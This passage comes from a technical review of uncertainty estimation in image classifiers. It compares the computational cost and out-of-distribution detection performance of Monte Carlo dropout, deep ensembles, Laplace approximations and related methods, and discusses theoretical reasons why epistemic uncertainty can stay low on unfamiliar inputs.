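The second estimate seems high for an image classifier. If a fraction r of the computation comes after the first dropout layer, everything before that layer has to run only once, and the total relative to one pass is

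(1 − r) + S · r

With 20 samples, prediction takes twice as much computation if 5% of the network's computation is repeated for each sample, and 10 times as much if 47% is repeated. Sampling only the last layer of a ResNet-50 20 times should add only about 1%. The survey's range of 2 to 10 times is consistent with networks that have dropout throughout their later layers, or with software that repeats work unnecessarily.

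Users have some choice in how many passes to run. Weiss and Tonella tried up to 100 dropout passes and found that about 20 gave nearly the full benefit. Hofman and colleagues used 100 passes for dropout but ten ensemble members. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) argues that dropout often needs more samples than methods that take more computation to train, because those methods represent the variety in the posterior more efficiently.

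*The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) contains some evidence for this. It reports the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predictions fit the labels better, for three tasks that a phone or wearable device might perform:

| Task | 10 dropout passes | 30 dropout passes | 10 ensemble members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing activities, mobile devices | 5.58 | 4.13 | 4.36 |
| Recognizing movement, body-worn sensors | 8.38 | 2.28 | 3.60 |
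| Recognizing spoken commands | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

With ten passes each, the ensemble did better than dropout on every task. With 30 passes, dropout matched or outperformed the ensemble but needed three times the computation.

### Running the passes in parallel

Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that dropout's forward passes don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time and take no longer than a single pass. To run 20 passes, a program copies the input 20 times and processes the copies as one batch. This suits dropout because every copy uses the same stored weights with its own random mask. Ensemble members have different weights, so they can't share an ordinary batch, but they can run at the same time on separate processors.

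Running the passes together as a batch saves more time when a single pass leaves more of the processor idle. Suppose a pass takes 10 ms and uses a quarter of the processor's capacity. Twenty passes then take 200 ms one after another and at best 50 ms in parallel. If a single pass already uses the full capacity, batching hardly helps. Batching doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a battery-powered device still uses most of the energy of 20 separate passes.

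Houben and colleagues call the passes "trivially parallelizable", but Weiss and Tonella caution that devices with limited resources may be unable to run them at the same time. Cars and phones often have this problem because their processors are busy with other work and manufacturers have little reason to pay for idle capacity.

Sometimes the delay doesn't matter. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) calls the overhead of repeated dropout passes minimal because its trajectory-prediction network is fast. Delay is also less of a problem when someone is viewing a plot than when a car has to brake.

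### Measurements on small devices and a car's detector

*The Benefit of the Doubt* measured prediction times for a five-layer network on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson TX2 and the less powerful Jetson Nano. The paper's method, which resembles the variance propagation of Postels and colleagues, needs a single pass. It took 9 to 19 ms, at most 20% longer than an ordinary network. Monte Carlo dropout took 20 to 28 times as long as the paper's method, and ensembles took 2 to 8 times as long.

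The ensembles were faster mainly because they had fewer members than dropout had passes. But they needed more memory, and with five members the Nano began swapping data heavily between its memory and much slower storage. Dropout needed no extra memory. On a device this small, the choice between them may depend on whether time or memory is more limited.

*On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications* (Rock, Azevedo and colleagues, 2021) tries to improve this trade-off by increasing the diversity of the subnetworks that dropout samples and having them branch. It reports prediction quality and uncertainty estimates close to a deep ensemble's, with faster predictions on mobile hardware.

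Zhang and colleagues timed their detector on a realistic driving task, where it finds an average of 97 boxes per scene in laser-scanner data. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h in the measured time.

| Method | Time per scene | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dropout passes | 525 ms | 7 m |
| Laplace with a backward pass per box value | 10,636 ms | 148 m |
| Laplace with ten perturbed forward passes | 542 ms | 8 m |

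With 97 boxes, the slower version of the Laplace approximation needs about 876 backward passes, while the faster version runs the network about as often as dropout does. The approximation covered only the output layers in this test, so a program that computed the earlier layers once and reused the result could presumably be much faster than either version.

### Where dropout is the more expensive choice

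Houben and colleagues wrote in their survey that Monte Carlo dropout scales better than Bayes by Backprop and the Kronecker form of Laplace. This mostly holds for full networks. Bayes by Backprop doubles the memory, requires more computation per training step and can fail to train. Kronecker factors can be many times larger than the network, and the standard linearized prediction is impractical when there are many outputs.

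Last-layer Laplace needs no retraining, adds about a fifth to the memory of a ResNet-50 and hardly slows prediction. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to scale than last-layer Laplace only if one wants uncertainty in all layers. IVON has also removed much of the added burden of training networks with learned weight distributions, but it still needs its own training run, twice the memory for the finished model and as many forward passes as dropout.

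Deep ensembles need far more training than dropout, but only once, while dropout needs extra passes for every prediction. With the ImageNet training times and sample numbers of Hofman and colleagues, the ensemble needs 22 more GPU hours to train, but dropout needs 100 passes for each image instead of 10. If a pass takes 1 ms on the same GPU, dropout's extra passes add up to 22 hours after 880,000 images, which a camera recording 30 frames per second produces in about 8 hours. With 20 dropout passes instead of 100, the camera would have to record for about 73 hours before the extra passes added up to the same GPU time.

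A manufacturer trains the ensemble once for a whole fleet. If GPU time in the cars counts the same as GPU time in training, a thousand cars with one camera each would use up the training time saved by Monte Carlo dropout in about half a minute with 100 passes, or four and a half minutes with 20.

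## How well the methods detect unfamiliar inputs in experiments

Monte Carlo dropout did well in early tests. In *Known Unknowns* (2016), Ramon Oliveira, Pedro Tabacof and Eduardo Valle withheld some classes of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from training, then used the networks' uncertainty to tell the withheld classes from the others. Monte Carlo dropout did this better than an ordinary network. On the digits, it was about as good as standard variational inference and much faster.

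*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared how different methods' predictions deteriorate as inputs move away from the training data, and deep ensembles did best overall. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann et al., 2023) tested larger networks and newer Bayesian methods. Combining several Bayesian approximations, each fitted around a different solution, generally improved accuracy and calibration. Both studies mostly used shifted inputs that still had a correct label, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting unfamiliar inputs.

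### The 2026 benchmark

The broadest direct comparison comes from Hofman and colleagues, who tested 23 methods in November 2026. For each method, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet or a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, three times with different random seeds.
2. Compute the method's score for epistemic uncertainty on familiar test images and on a set of unfamiliar ones.
3. Trim the larger of the two sets so that both have the same size, and compute the AUROC.
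4. Average the AUROCs over the near sets and over the far sets.

For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, which contains 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's own, and NINCO, which contains 5,879 images that its creators inspected one by one to make sure none shows an ImageNet object. The far sets contain photographs of plant and animal species (iNaturalist) and of surface textures. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

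| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Mean-field network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Variational last layer | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.812 | 0.861 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
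| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

The deep ensemble is the only method in the table that beats the single network in all four columns. Monte Carlo dropout matches the single network on ImageNet and does worse on CIFAR-10. In the near CIFAR-10 test, the single network ranks 12.8% of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order (counting ties as half), compared with 16.2% for dropout and 9.9% for the ensemble.

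On the near CIFAR-10 test, the AUROCs of the single network, dropout and the ensemble had standard deviations of at most 0.002 across seeds, too small to explain the gaps between the methods. The far CIFAR-10 results are less certain because the single network had a standard deviation of 0.014, nearly as large as the gap between its AUROC and the ensemble's.

Ensembles also did best in the digit experiment of Pawlowski and colleagues, who used much smaller networks and their own code. In a separate study, Daxberger and colleagues also found almost no difference between Laplace and an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, Laplace detected far inputs as well as the ensemble did, without the GPU time needed for about eight additional training runs.

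The ensemble may be at a disadvantage on ImageNet because its members shared their starting weights. In the near test, it beat the single network by 0.006 on ImageNet and by 0.029 on CIFAR-10, where each member had its own random start. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the shared start can explain only part of the difference.

Hofman and colleagues did not include IVON or posterior samplers in their comparison, and their detection results don't include SWAG. Their mean-field network uses the older Bayes by Backprop, so its low scores don't show how well a network trained with IVON would do.

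### Where the dropout layers were

Hofman and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 passes per image. They don't say which layers received dropout, which matters because a standard ResNet has no dropout layers.

Their software, probly, includes DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of whole units. According to the documentation page *Dropconnect Transformation*, this function replaces each linear layer in a network. If probly's dropout function also targets linear layers, it would place dropout only before the last layer of a ResNet, because all the other layers with weights are convolutions or normalization layers. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe the same placement for one of the dropout variants they tested with probly.

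If the benchmark also used this placement, its dropout results are for last-layer dropout. The mean-field network had a Gaussian for every weight in its convolutions and its last layer, so the comparison would be between a method that covers one layer and a method that covers the whole network. The results wouldn't show whether dropout throughout the network would detect unfamiliar images better or worse.

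However, 100 passes was a generous number, since Weiss and Tonella had found about 20 to be nearly enough. If those passes repeated only the last layer, they would take much less computation than the ensemble's ten full passes.

Paplhám and colleagues added dropout with a rate of 0.1 before the last layer of CIFAR-10 networks that were already trained. Using the mutual information across passes, these networks detected near inputs with an AUROC of 0.834 and far inputs with 0.874. The ordinary networks in the original benchmark, which seem to be the same ones, reached 0.872 and 0.912 with a single pass. If the weights are the same, worse training can't explain the gap, so the disagreement between last-layer dropout passes was a poorer signal than the unmodified network's output.

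Training with dropout made little difference. With a dropout rate of 0.5 throughout training, the AUROC was 0.837 for near inputs and 0.893 for far ones, still below the ordinary network's scores.

### Two kinds of score

The comparison with the single network also involves two different kinds of score. The benchmark used mutual information to score dropout, the mean-field network and the ensemble. Mutual information measures disagreement between predictions, so it is always zero for a single network, which makes only one prediction per input. The single network's score must therefore measure total uncertainty, for example by the entropy or the top probability, though Hofman and colleagues don't specify which.

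This makes it hard to tell whether dropout had a lower AUROC on CIFAR-10 because its averaged prediction was worse or because mutual information was the wrong score. The clearest test would apply the same total-uncertainty score to both, but the benchmark doesn't report that. In the language-model experiments of Chun and colleagues, dropout did better with the top probability than with mutual information on both training sets, so the benchmark may understate how well dropout can detect unfamiliar inputs.

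Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, raised the single network's near AUROC on ImageNet from 0.777 to 0.788, higher than any method in the table, including the ten-member ensemble. It raised the far AUROC from 0.779 to 0.803, still below Laplace and the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, and the ensemble still scored clearly higher.

Temperature scaling can't change the order of inputs when there are only two classes, but with 1,000 it can. Suppose that for image A, one rival class is 1 logit behind the top class and all the others are very far behind. For image B, all 999 rivals are 8 logits behind. The top probabilities are:

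| Temperature | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.749 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.052 |

At a temperature of 1, the network appears slightly more confident about image B. At a temperature of 2, it appears far less confident about it, because the many classes with much lower scores now add up to a larger share of the probability. A detector based on the top probability would therefore rank the two images in opposite orders at the two temperatures.

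For unfamiliar inputs that resemble ImageNet images, scaling a single network's outputs by one number, fitted on held-out familiar images, improved detection at least as much as training nine additional networks. An unscaled single network is therefore a rather weak baseline for judging Bayesian methods.

### Changing the score without changing the networks

The choice of score also matters for ensembles. Hofman and colleagues applied a method called the credal wrapper to exactly the same ten trained networks as their deep ensemble. It works in three steps:

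1. For each class, find the lowest and highest probability that any member gives it.
2. Consider every probability distribution that stays within these limits.
3. Use the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among those distributions as the epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose nine networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and one predicts (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information is only 0.10, because it averages over all ten networks and nine of them agree. The credal score is 0.64, because it depends only on the most extreme predictions, so one network that differs from the rest is enough to flag the input as unfamiliar. The score would be the same if five networks had predicted (0.5, 0.5).

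| Score for the same ensemble | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The new score improved every result without additional training. It added 0.017 on near ImageNet inputs, almost three times the ensemble's gain over a single network, and 0.024 on far CIFAR-10 inputs, where the ensemble's gain was 0.016.

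A related method trains ten mean-field networks with priors of different widths and also scores inputs by the limits of the networks' predictions. Its AUROC on near inputs was 0.800 for ImageNet, compared with 0.748 for one mean-field network, and 0.872 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.828. Some of the gain may come from the score rather than the additional networks. Even with ten networks, this method only matched one ordinary network on near inputs for CIFAR-10.

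Other scores made the results worse. Hofman and colleagues repeated their tests with two alternatives to mutual information:

- The **zero-one** score measures how much probability each pass would lose, on average, by switching from its own top class to the top class of the averaged prediction. It is zero whenever all passes have the same top class.
- The **Brier** score adds up, over the classes, the variance of the probabilities across passes.

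On the NINCO images, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Mutual information | Zero-one | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.870 | 0.809 | 0.758 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.849 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
| Mean-field network | 0.803 | 0.649 | 0.754 |

The Laplace approximation performs best with mutual information, but with the Brier score it does worse than the ensemble and ties with dropout. The networks, images and seeds are the same in every column, yet reporting only the first column would lead to a different recommendation than reporting only the last.

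The zero-one score also shows how little the dropout passes differ. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, dropout's AUROC was 0.838 with mutual information but only 0.608 with the zero-one score. The ensemble's AUROC fell less, from 0.901 to 0.799. Dropout passes usually gave the same top class even for unfamiliar images, so most images tied at zero and could be told apart only by the size of the probabilities.

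Mutual information was the best of the three scores for almost every method and test set. This supports using it as a default, though the credal wrapper shows that a better score may exist.

### Changing the test images

The averages over near and far sets hide large differences between individual sets. With mutual information as the score, the ImageNet results were:

| Method | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
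|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.707 | 0.840 | 0.769 | 0.791 |
| Mean-field network | 0.692 | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.781 |
| Laplace | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.799 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.815 |

Laplace did best on NINCO and the textures, and the ensemble did best on SSB-hard and iNaturalist. NINCO is classed as a near set, yet all four methods detected its images better than those in either of the far sets. Zhang and colleagues had sorted the ImageNet sets by their difficulty for existing detectors, but that order evidently doesn't hold for these methods.

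On CIFAR-10, dropout can outperform the ensemble, depending on which unfamiliar images are used. With handwritten digits, dropout had an AUROC of 0.945 and the ensemble 0.939, a difference of about two standard deviations. With textures, the ensemble led by 0.930 to 0.865, and with CIFAR-100 by 0.901 to 0.838. Experiments often use digits because they are easy to obtain, but digits look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. The tree stump on the road appears in an otherwise ordinary street scene, so the CIFAR-100 result is probably more relevant to that problem.

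### Methods that share most of a network

The benchmark gives some reason for caution about methods that cover only the last layer. The variational last layer had the lowest AUROC in three of the four columns of the main table, and on near ImageNet inputs its AUROC was 0.094 below the single network's. It still classified well, and on CIFAR-10, rejecting its most uncertain predictions improved its accuracy about as much as it did for the single network.

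A "subensemble", made of ten separately trained last layers that share one network body, did even worse on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.502 for near inputs and 0.498 for far ones, no better than guessing.

Once the features are fixed, the usual classification loss with weight decay has only one minimum for the last layer's weights. Training therefore leads every ensemble member to the same weights regardless of its random start, as in the one-weight network. The remaining disagreement is mostly noise from the last steps of training.

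However, the result differs between papers. Paplhám and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.863 for a subensemble on the same data. One possible cause of the gap is that last layers keep some of their initial differences if training stops before they converge. The gap is large enough that neither paper's result is a good basis for a general conclusion.

The benchmark also includes Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which needs only one forward pass and no distribution over the weights. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags inputs whose features have low density under these Gaussians. During training, it limits how much each layer can stretch or compress distances, so that unusual images are more likely to end up with unusual features.

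On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.899 for near inputs and 0.935 for far ones. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.798 for far inputs but only 0.681 for near ones, almost 0.1 lower than an ordinary network's. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to users who need good results across several tasks, and DDU to those who also need efficiency. Their ImageNet results are a reason to test DDU on near inputs before relying on it.

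### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and finding errors

A detector's AUROC depends on the unfamiliar images chosen for the test. Paplhám and colleagues propose a test of epistemic uncertainty that needs no unfamiliar images. It measures whether the uncertainty score is high where the network's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, a difference they call the regret.

Computing the regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't contain. CIFAR-10H approximates them with about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, the reference probability of "cat" is 0.9. Under the usual log loss, the regret is the KL divergence of the network's prediction from this reference. If there are only two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats.

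The test accepts the images with the lowest uncertainty first and tracks the average regret of the accepted images as their number grows. Suppose four images have regrets of 0, 0, 0 and 1. With a perfect uncertainty score, the bad image comes last, so the running averages are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.06. If the bad image comes third, the mean is 0.15. A random order gives a mean of 0.25 on average.

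The mean depends on the size of the errors as well as their order, since doubling every regret doubles the mean. Paplhám and colleagues therefore also report a normalized version, which is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random one. In the example with the bad image in third place, the normalized value is 0.44.

They tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10. For both regret columns, lower is better:

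| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Regret, normalized | Regret, raw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.246 | 0.112 | 90.0% |
| Mean-field network | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 89.1% |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.476 | 0.191 | 94.8% |
| Deep ensemble, five members | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.478 | 0.136 | 95.9% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1, added after training | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.540 | 0.197 | 94.9% |
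| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.893 | 0.557 | 0.228 | 93.4% |

Paplhám and colleagues reused most of the 2026 benchmark's trained CIFAR-10 networks, so their detection columns do not independently confirm its results. The reuse also explains why several of their AUROCs differ from the benchmark's by only 0.001. Their useful new finding is that five members of the ensemble detected unfamiliar images as well as all ten had.

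The methods rank differently in the new regret columns. SWAG is among the worst in the table at detecting unfamiliar images, but it has the best normalized and raw regret. The mean-field network beats the ensemble only on normalized regret, because it ranks its own errors better but makes more of them. Raw regret matters to someone choosing one system to deploy, and by that measure the ensemble comes second to SWAG.

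SWAG's detection results may also depend on its settings. Its networks continued training at a fairly high learning rate of 0.05 and were about five percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. A lower rate might have preserved more accuracy, but it would also have made the Gaussian narrower.

Across all 14 methods, the rankings by AUROC on near inputs and by normalized regret had a correlation of 0.18. For far inputs, the correlation was 0.04. Random variation between seeds can't explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two different seeds correlated at 0.93.

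A comparison of 14 methods is a small sample. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.18 would come up about half the time, but the result is also compatible with a moderate true correlation. The correlation with near detection also depends on the loss, rising to 0.53 when Paplhám and colleagues measured regret by the zero-one loss, which only counts wrong classes.

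Results on other datasets were mixed. The correlation with near detection was 0.64 for estimating age from photographs of faces. The median correlation was 0.21 across eight specialized image collections, which covered subjects such as plankton and animal bones and had between 310 and 12,280 images each. On the smallest collection, regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of only 0.02, so with so little data, which method ranked best was largely a matter of chance.

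Detecting unfamiliar inputs and ranking inputs by regret are different tasks, even in theory. The best possible detector ranks inputs by how much more common they are in the unfamiliar set than in the training data. Regret depends on whether the network's prediction is right, but this ratio doesn't, because it doesn't involve labels. CIFAR-10H also contains only familiar images, so a method could rank them perfectly by regret and still fail to detect an unfamiliar input such as the tree stump.

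For all six methods in the table, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty score ranked the log-loss regret slightly better than the epistemic part did, even though the epistemic part is supposed to estimate regret. For dropout with a rate of 0.5, the normalized regret was 0.517 with the aleatoric part and 0.557 with the epistemic part. For the ensemble, the figures were 0.450 and 0.478. The two parts were strongly correlated in these networks, so at least on CIFAR-10, the subtraction that defines mutual information did not isolate the reducible error.

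### Faces without people

The age-estimation experiment was also the hardest detection test. Paplhám and colleagues froze a network already trained to estimate age, then used each of the 14 methods to train a small two-layer network on its features. The training set contained only 4,113 photographs. For the near set, they ran face-detection software on images from the web and kept 2,000 detected faces that did not belong to a photographed person, such as those of drawings, dolls, statues and animals. No one could sensibly estimate an age for these.

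No method did well. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.480, slightly worse than chance, to 0.675.

The frozen features contained the information needed to detect the unfamiliar faces. A linear classifier trained on these features, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar faces, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.983. Part of that was due to the source of the images, since the classifier also separated real faces found on the web from the familiar photographs, with an AUROC of 0.936. But when all the images came from the web, it still separated real faces from drawings, dolls and animals with an AUROC of 0.956.

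Unlike the 14 methods, the linear classifier had the advantage of learning from examples of the unfamiliar images. Still, its results show that the methods' poor scores were not simply due to a lack of difference in the features. The features of a doll differed measurably from those of a person, but the uncertainty estimates did not reflect most of that difference.

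## Why uncertainty can stay low on unfamiliar inputs

In the age-estimation test, the network's features distinguished dolls and drawings from people, but the uncertainty scores mostly did not reflect the difference. This can have several causes. The approximation may be too crude to capture uncertainty that the exact posterior would have. The exact posterior may itself have low uncertainty because of the network's architecture and prior. Or epistemic uncertainty may measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Better sampling would help only if the approximation is the cause.

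### The gap between two clusters

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, some common approximations can't make uncertainty rise in the gap between two clusters of training data, where one would expect it to. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

The result for Monte Carlo dropout is stricter. If dropout acts on the hidden units but not the inputs, the output variance is a convex function of the input. On a line between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. So if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them.

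For a mean-field Gaussian, take two points p and q and a third point r on the line between them. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

under either of two conditions:

- the line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q;
- the line crosses a plane on which one input coordinate is zero, at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

With a standard deviation of 0.1 at both ends, the standard deviation at r is then at most 0.14.

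Most of the proof fits in one formula. Hold the first layer fixed and write the output as b + Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i. If the output weights are independent, the variance is

Var(b) + Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))²

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so each term is convex, and so is their sum. Dropout on the hidden units leaves the first layer fixed, which completes the proof for dropout. A mean-field Gaussian also makes the first layer random, which adds a non-convex term and weakens the bound.

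A small network shows what the independence assumption rules out. Let the output be b + w₁ ReLU(x) + w₂ ReLU(−x), with clusters at −1 and 1, and give each of the three parameters a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If w₁ and w₂ always equal −b, the output is b(1 − |x|), which is certain at both clusters and uncertain between them. If the parameters are independent, the pattern reverses:

| Input | Standard deviation, correlated parameters | Standard deviation, independent parameters |
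|---|---|---|
| −1 (cluster) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0 (gap) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (cluster) | 0 | 1.41 |

The theorems apply to every distribution in these families, so they hold whatever the optimizer or prior. Foong and colleagues checked this by training networks with 50 hidden units to match a variance that peaks in the gap, instead of using the usual objective. Dropout's variance still came out almost constant.

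Low uncertainty in the gap would not be an approximation error if the exact posterior had it too, as in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact variance is also convex. They therefore fitted one-hidden-layer networks to two clusters of points in the plane, and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and exact inference for an infinitely wide network as references for the exact posterior. The references agreed almost perfectly, and both were much less certain in the gap than near the data. The mean-field network and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

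In principle, networks with two hidden layers don't have this restriction. For any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance on a bounded region, some network of this depth can approximate both as closely as desired, with either mean-field Gaussians or dropout. The result fails at every depth if dropout is applied to the inputs, because the variance then can't be small at two points whose average predictions differ a lot.

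Like the proof by Farquhar and colleagues, this one shows that a good distribution exists but not that training will find it. Foong and colleagues found that deeper networks trained by variational inference could still be overconfident in the gap. Depth therefore removes the mathematical obstacle, but optimizing the training objective may still produce a distribution with the same limitation.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Gaps between clusters matter most when inputs have few dimensions, as with locations or times, and a photograph of a tree stump isn't halfway between two training images in any obvious sense. But the formula also applies to a deep network with dropout only before its last layer, with the network's features in place of the hidden units. The variance of each logit is then convex in the features. If the features of a photograph of a doll are a weighted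 average of those of several training photographs, the variance of each logit can't exceed the highest variance of that logit among those training photographs.

### When the exact posterior is confident

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question the assumption that exact inference would solve the problem. Their simplest counterexample is a model that allows only two hypotheses, g and h, which differ at every input. Training data from a limited range are enough to identify g as correct, after which no uncertainty remains, even for inputs outside that range.

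For example, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. After 20 examples generated by g, the odds against h are typically about 22,000 to 1. The standard deviation of the prediction is then about 0.007 at every input, even a million times further out than any training example. Uncertainty stays low even though the inference is exact, because the model has no hypothesis that agrees with g on the training data and differs from it elsewhere.

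*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example where uncertainty instead stays high on an unfamiliar input. All training inputs are at x = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At x = 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data carry no information about J, so the mutual information between J and the label at x = 1 stays at log 2, or 0.693 nats, however many training examples there are. A single label from x = 1 would reduce it to zero.

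Both models perform Bayesian updating correctly, but only Young's prior includes hypotheses that fit the training data equally well and give different predictions for the unfamiliar input. A Bayesian neural network's ability to flag a tree stump as unfamiliar therefore depends on which functions its architecture and weight prior make plausible.

D'Angelo and Henning studied this with infinitely wide networks, which turn into Gaussian processes under suitable priors. A Gaussian process is defined by its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and its posterior has an exact formula. After one training example at x₁ with noise variance σ², the variance at x is

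k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), suits a detector best. It depends only on the distance between two inputs relative to a length scale l. When an input is far from the data, its covariance with the training inputs is practically zero, so its variance returns to the prior value.

A wide ReLU network has a different kernel. With one hidden layer and no biases, it is proportional to

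‖x‖ ‖x′‖ · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where θ is the angle between the inputs. This kernel depends on length and direction but not on distance as such. Suppose the only training example is at (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, l is 1, and both kernels have a value of 1 at the training input. The posterior standard deviations are:

| Input | Distance from the training example | RBF kernel | ReLU network |
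|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The ReLU network's uncertainty is lower at (0.2, 0), where it has no training data, than at its training example. Its outputs scale with the input, so an input one fifth as long has one fifth of the uncertainty. Kristiadi and colleagues proved their guarantee for inputs that grow without limit, so it does not apply here.

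D'Angelo and Henning tested infinitely wide networks with common architectures on data from two clusters and found that the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns, so infinite width was not the cause.

Some other activation functions do better. A wide network with cosine units has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, plus an extra term that makes the mirror image −x of a training input count as nearby. Large biases in the prior suppress this term. Networks built from radial basis functions also come close to an RBF kernel, but neither design is common in image classifiers.

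### Directions the data never test

Some uncertainty does survive any amount of training data. Rosso and colleagues derive the condition for the linearized Laplace approximation. In the notation used earlier for that method, J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If J(x) has nothing in common with the derivatives at any training example, the covariance of the logits is

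γ² J(x) J(x)ᵀ

where γ² is the prior variance. This is exactly what it was before training. The two-weight example behaves this way at (1, −1), where the standard deviation stays at 1.41. An unfamiliar photograph, however, contains edges, colours and textures that occur in the training images as well, so its derivatives usually overlap with theirs and much of the prior's uncertainty disappears.

The uncertainty that remains isn't always useful. In a second 2021 paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues argued that this uncertainty explains why their near-exact posterior did badly on corrupted images. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weights never affect a training prediction, so their posterior equals their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks these weights towards zero, but they keep random values in posterior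 samples.

Suppose a first-layer unit receives 100 such pixels through weights with a prior standard deviation of 1, and camera noise raises each pixel to 0.1. The unit's input then varies across posterior samples with a standard deviation of 1, although an ordinary network would nearly ignore the noise. This variation may be useful as a warning that something has changed, but it harms the prediction, since the picture may still show a recognizable dog.

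### Priors over functions

An obvious remedy is to choose a better prior. A standard Gaussian over the weights is chosen for convenience, and few people have any opinion about the plausible value of an individual weight. One can instead specify a prior over functions, such as a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, and adjust the distribution over weights until functions sampled from the network resemble samples from that prior. Rosso and colleagues used priors of this kind in some of their posterior-sampling runs.

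D'Angelo and Henning accept that adjusting the prior this way can work, but they note that it controls the prior only at the chosen set of inputs where it compares functions. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore requires including similar inputs in that set. This comes close to Outlier Exposure, which trains directly on unfamiliar examples.

They also argue that good detection and good generalization can conflict. A network generalizes because its prior links the outputs at different inputs. For instance, an image network's prior may favor giving a dog the same label when it moves across the picture, although the shifted photograph may be far from the original in pixel values. An RBF kernel on pixels would flag a tree stump as new, but it would also flag most new photographs of dogs. Any assumption that lets a network make confident predictions on new photographs of dogs can also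 make it confident on unfamiliar objects. The ideal prior would generalize across exactly the changes that don't affect the correct output, but nobody knows how to specify one for photographs.

### What an ideal detector would compute

Even a perfect prior might not make epistemic uncertainty the right score. Let p_id(x) be the probability density of familiar inputs and p_ood(x) that of unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result of statistics that Paplhám and colleagues apply here, the best possible detector flags an input when the ratio

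p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

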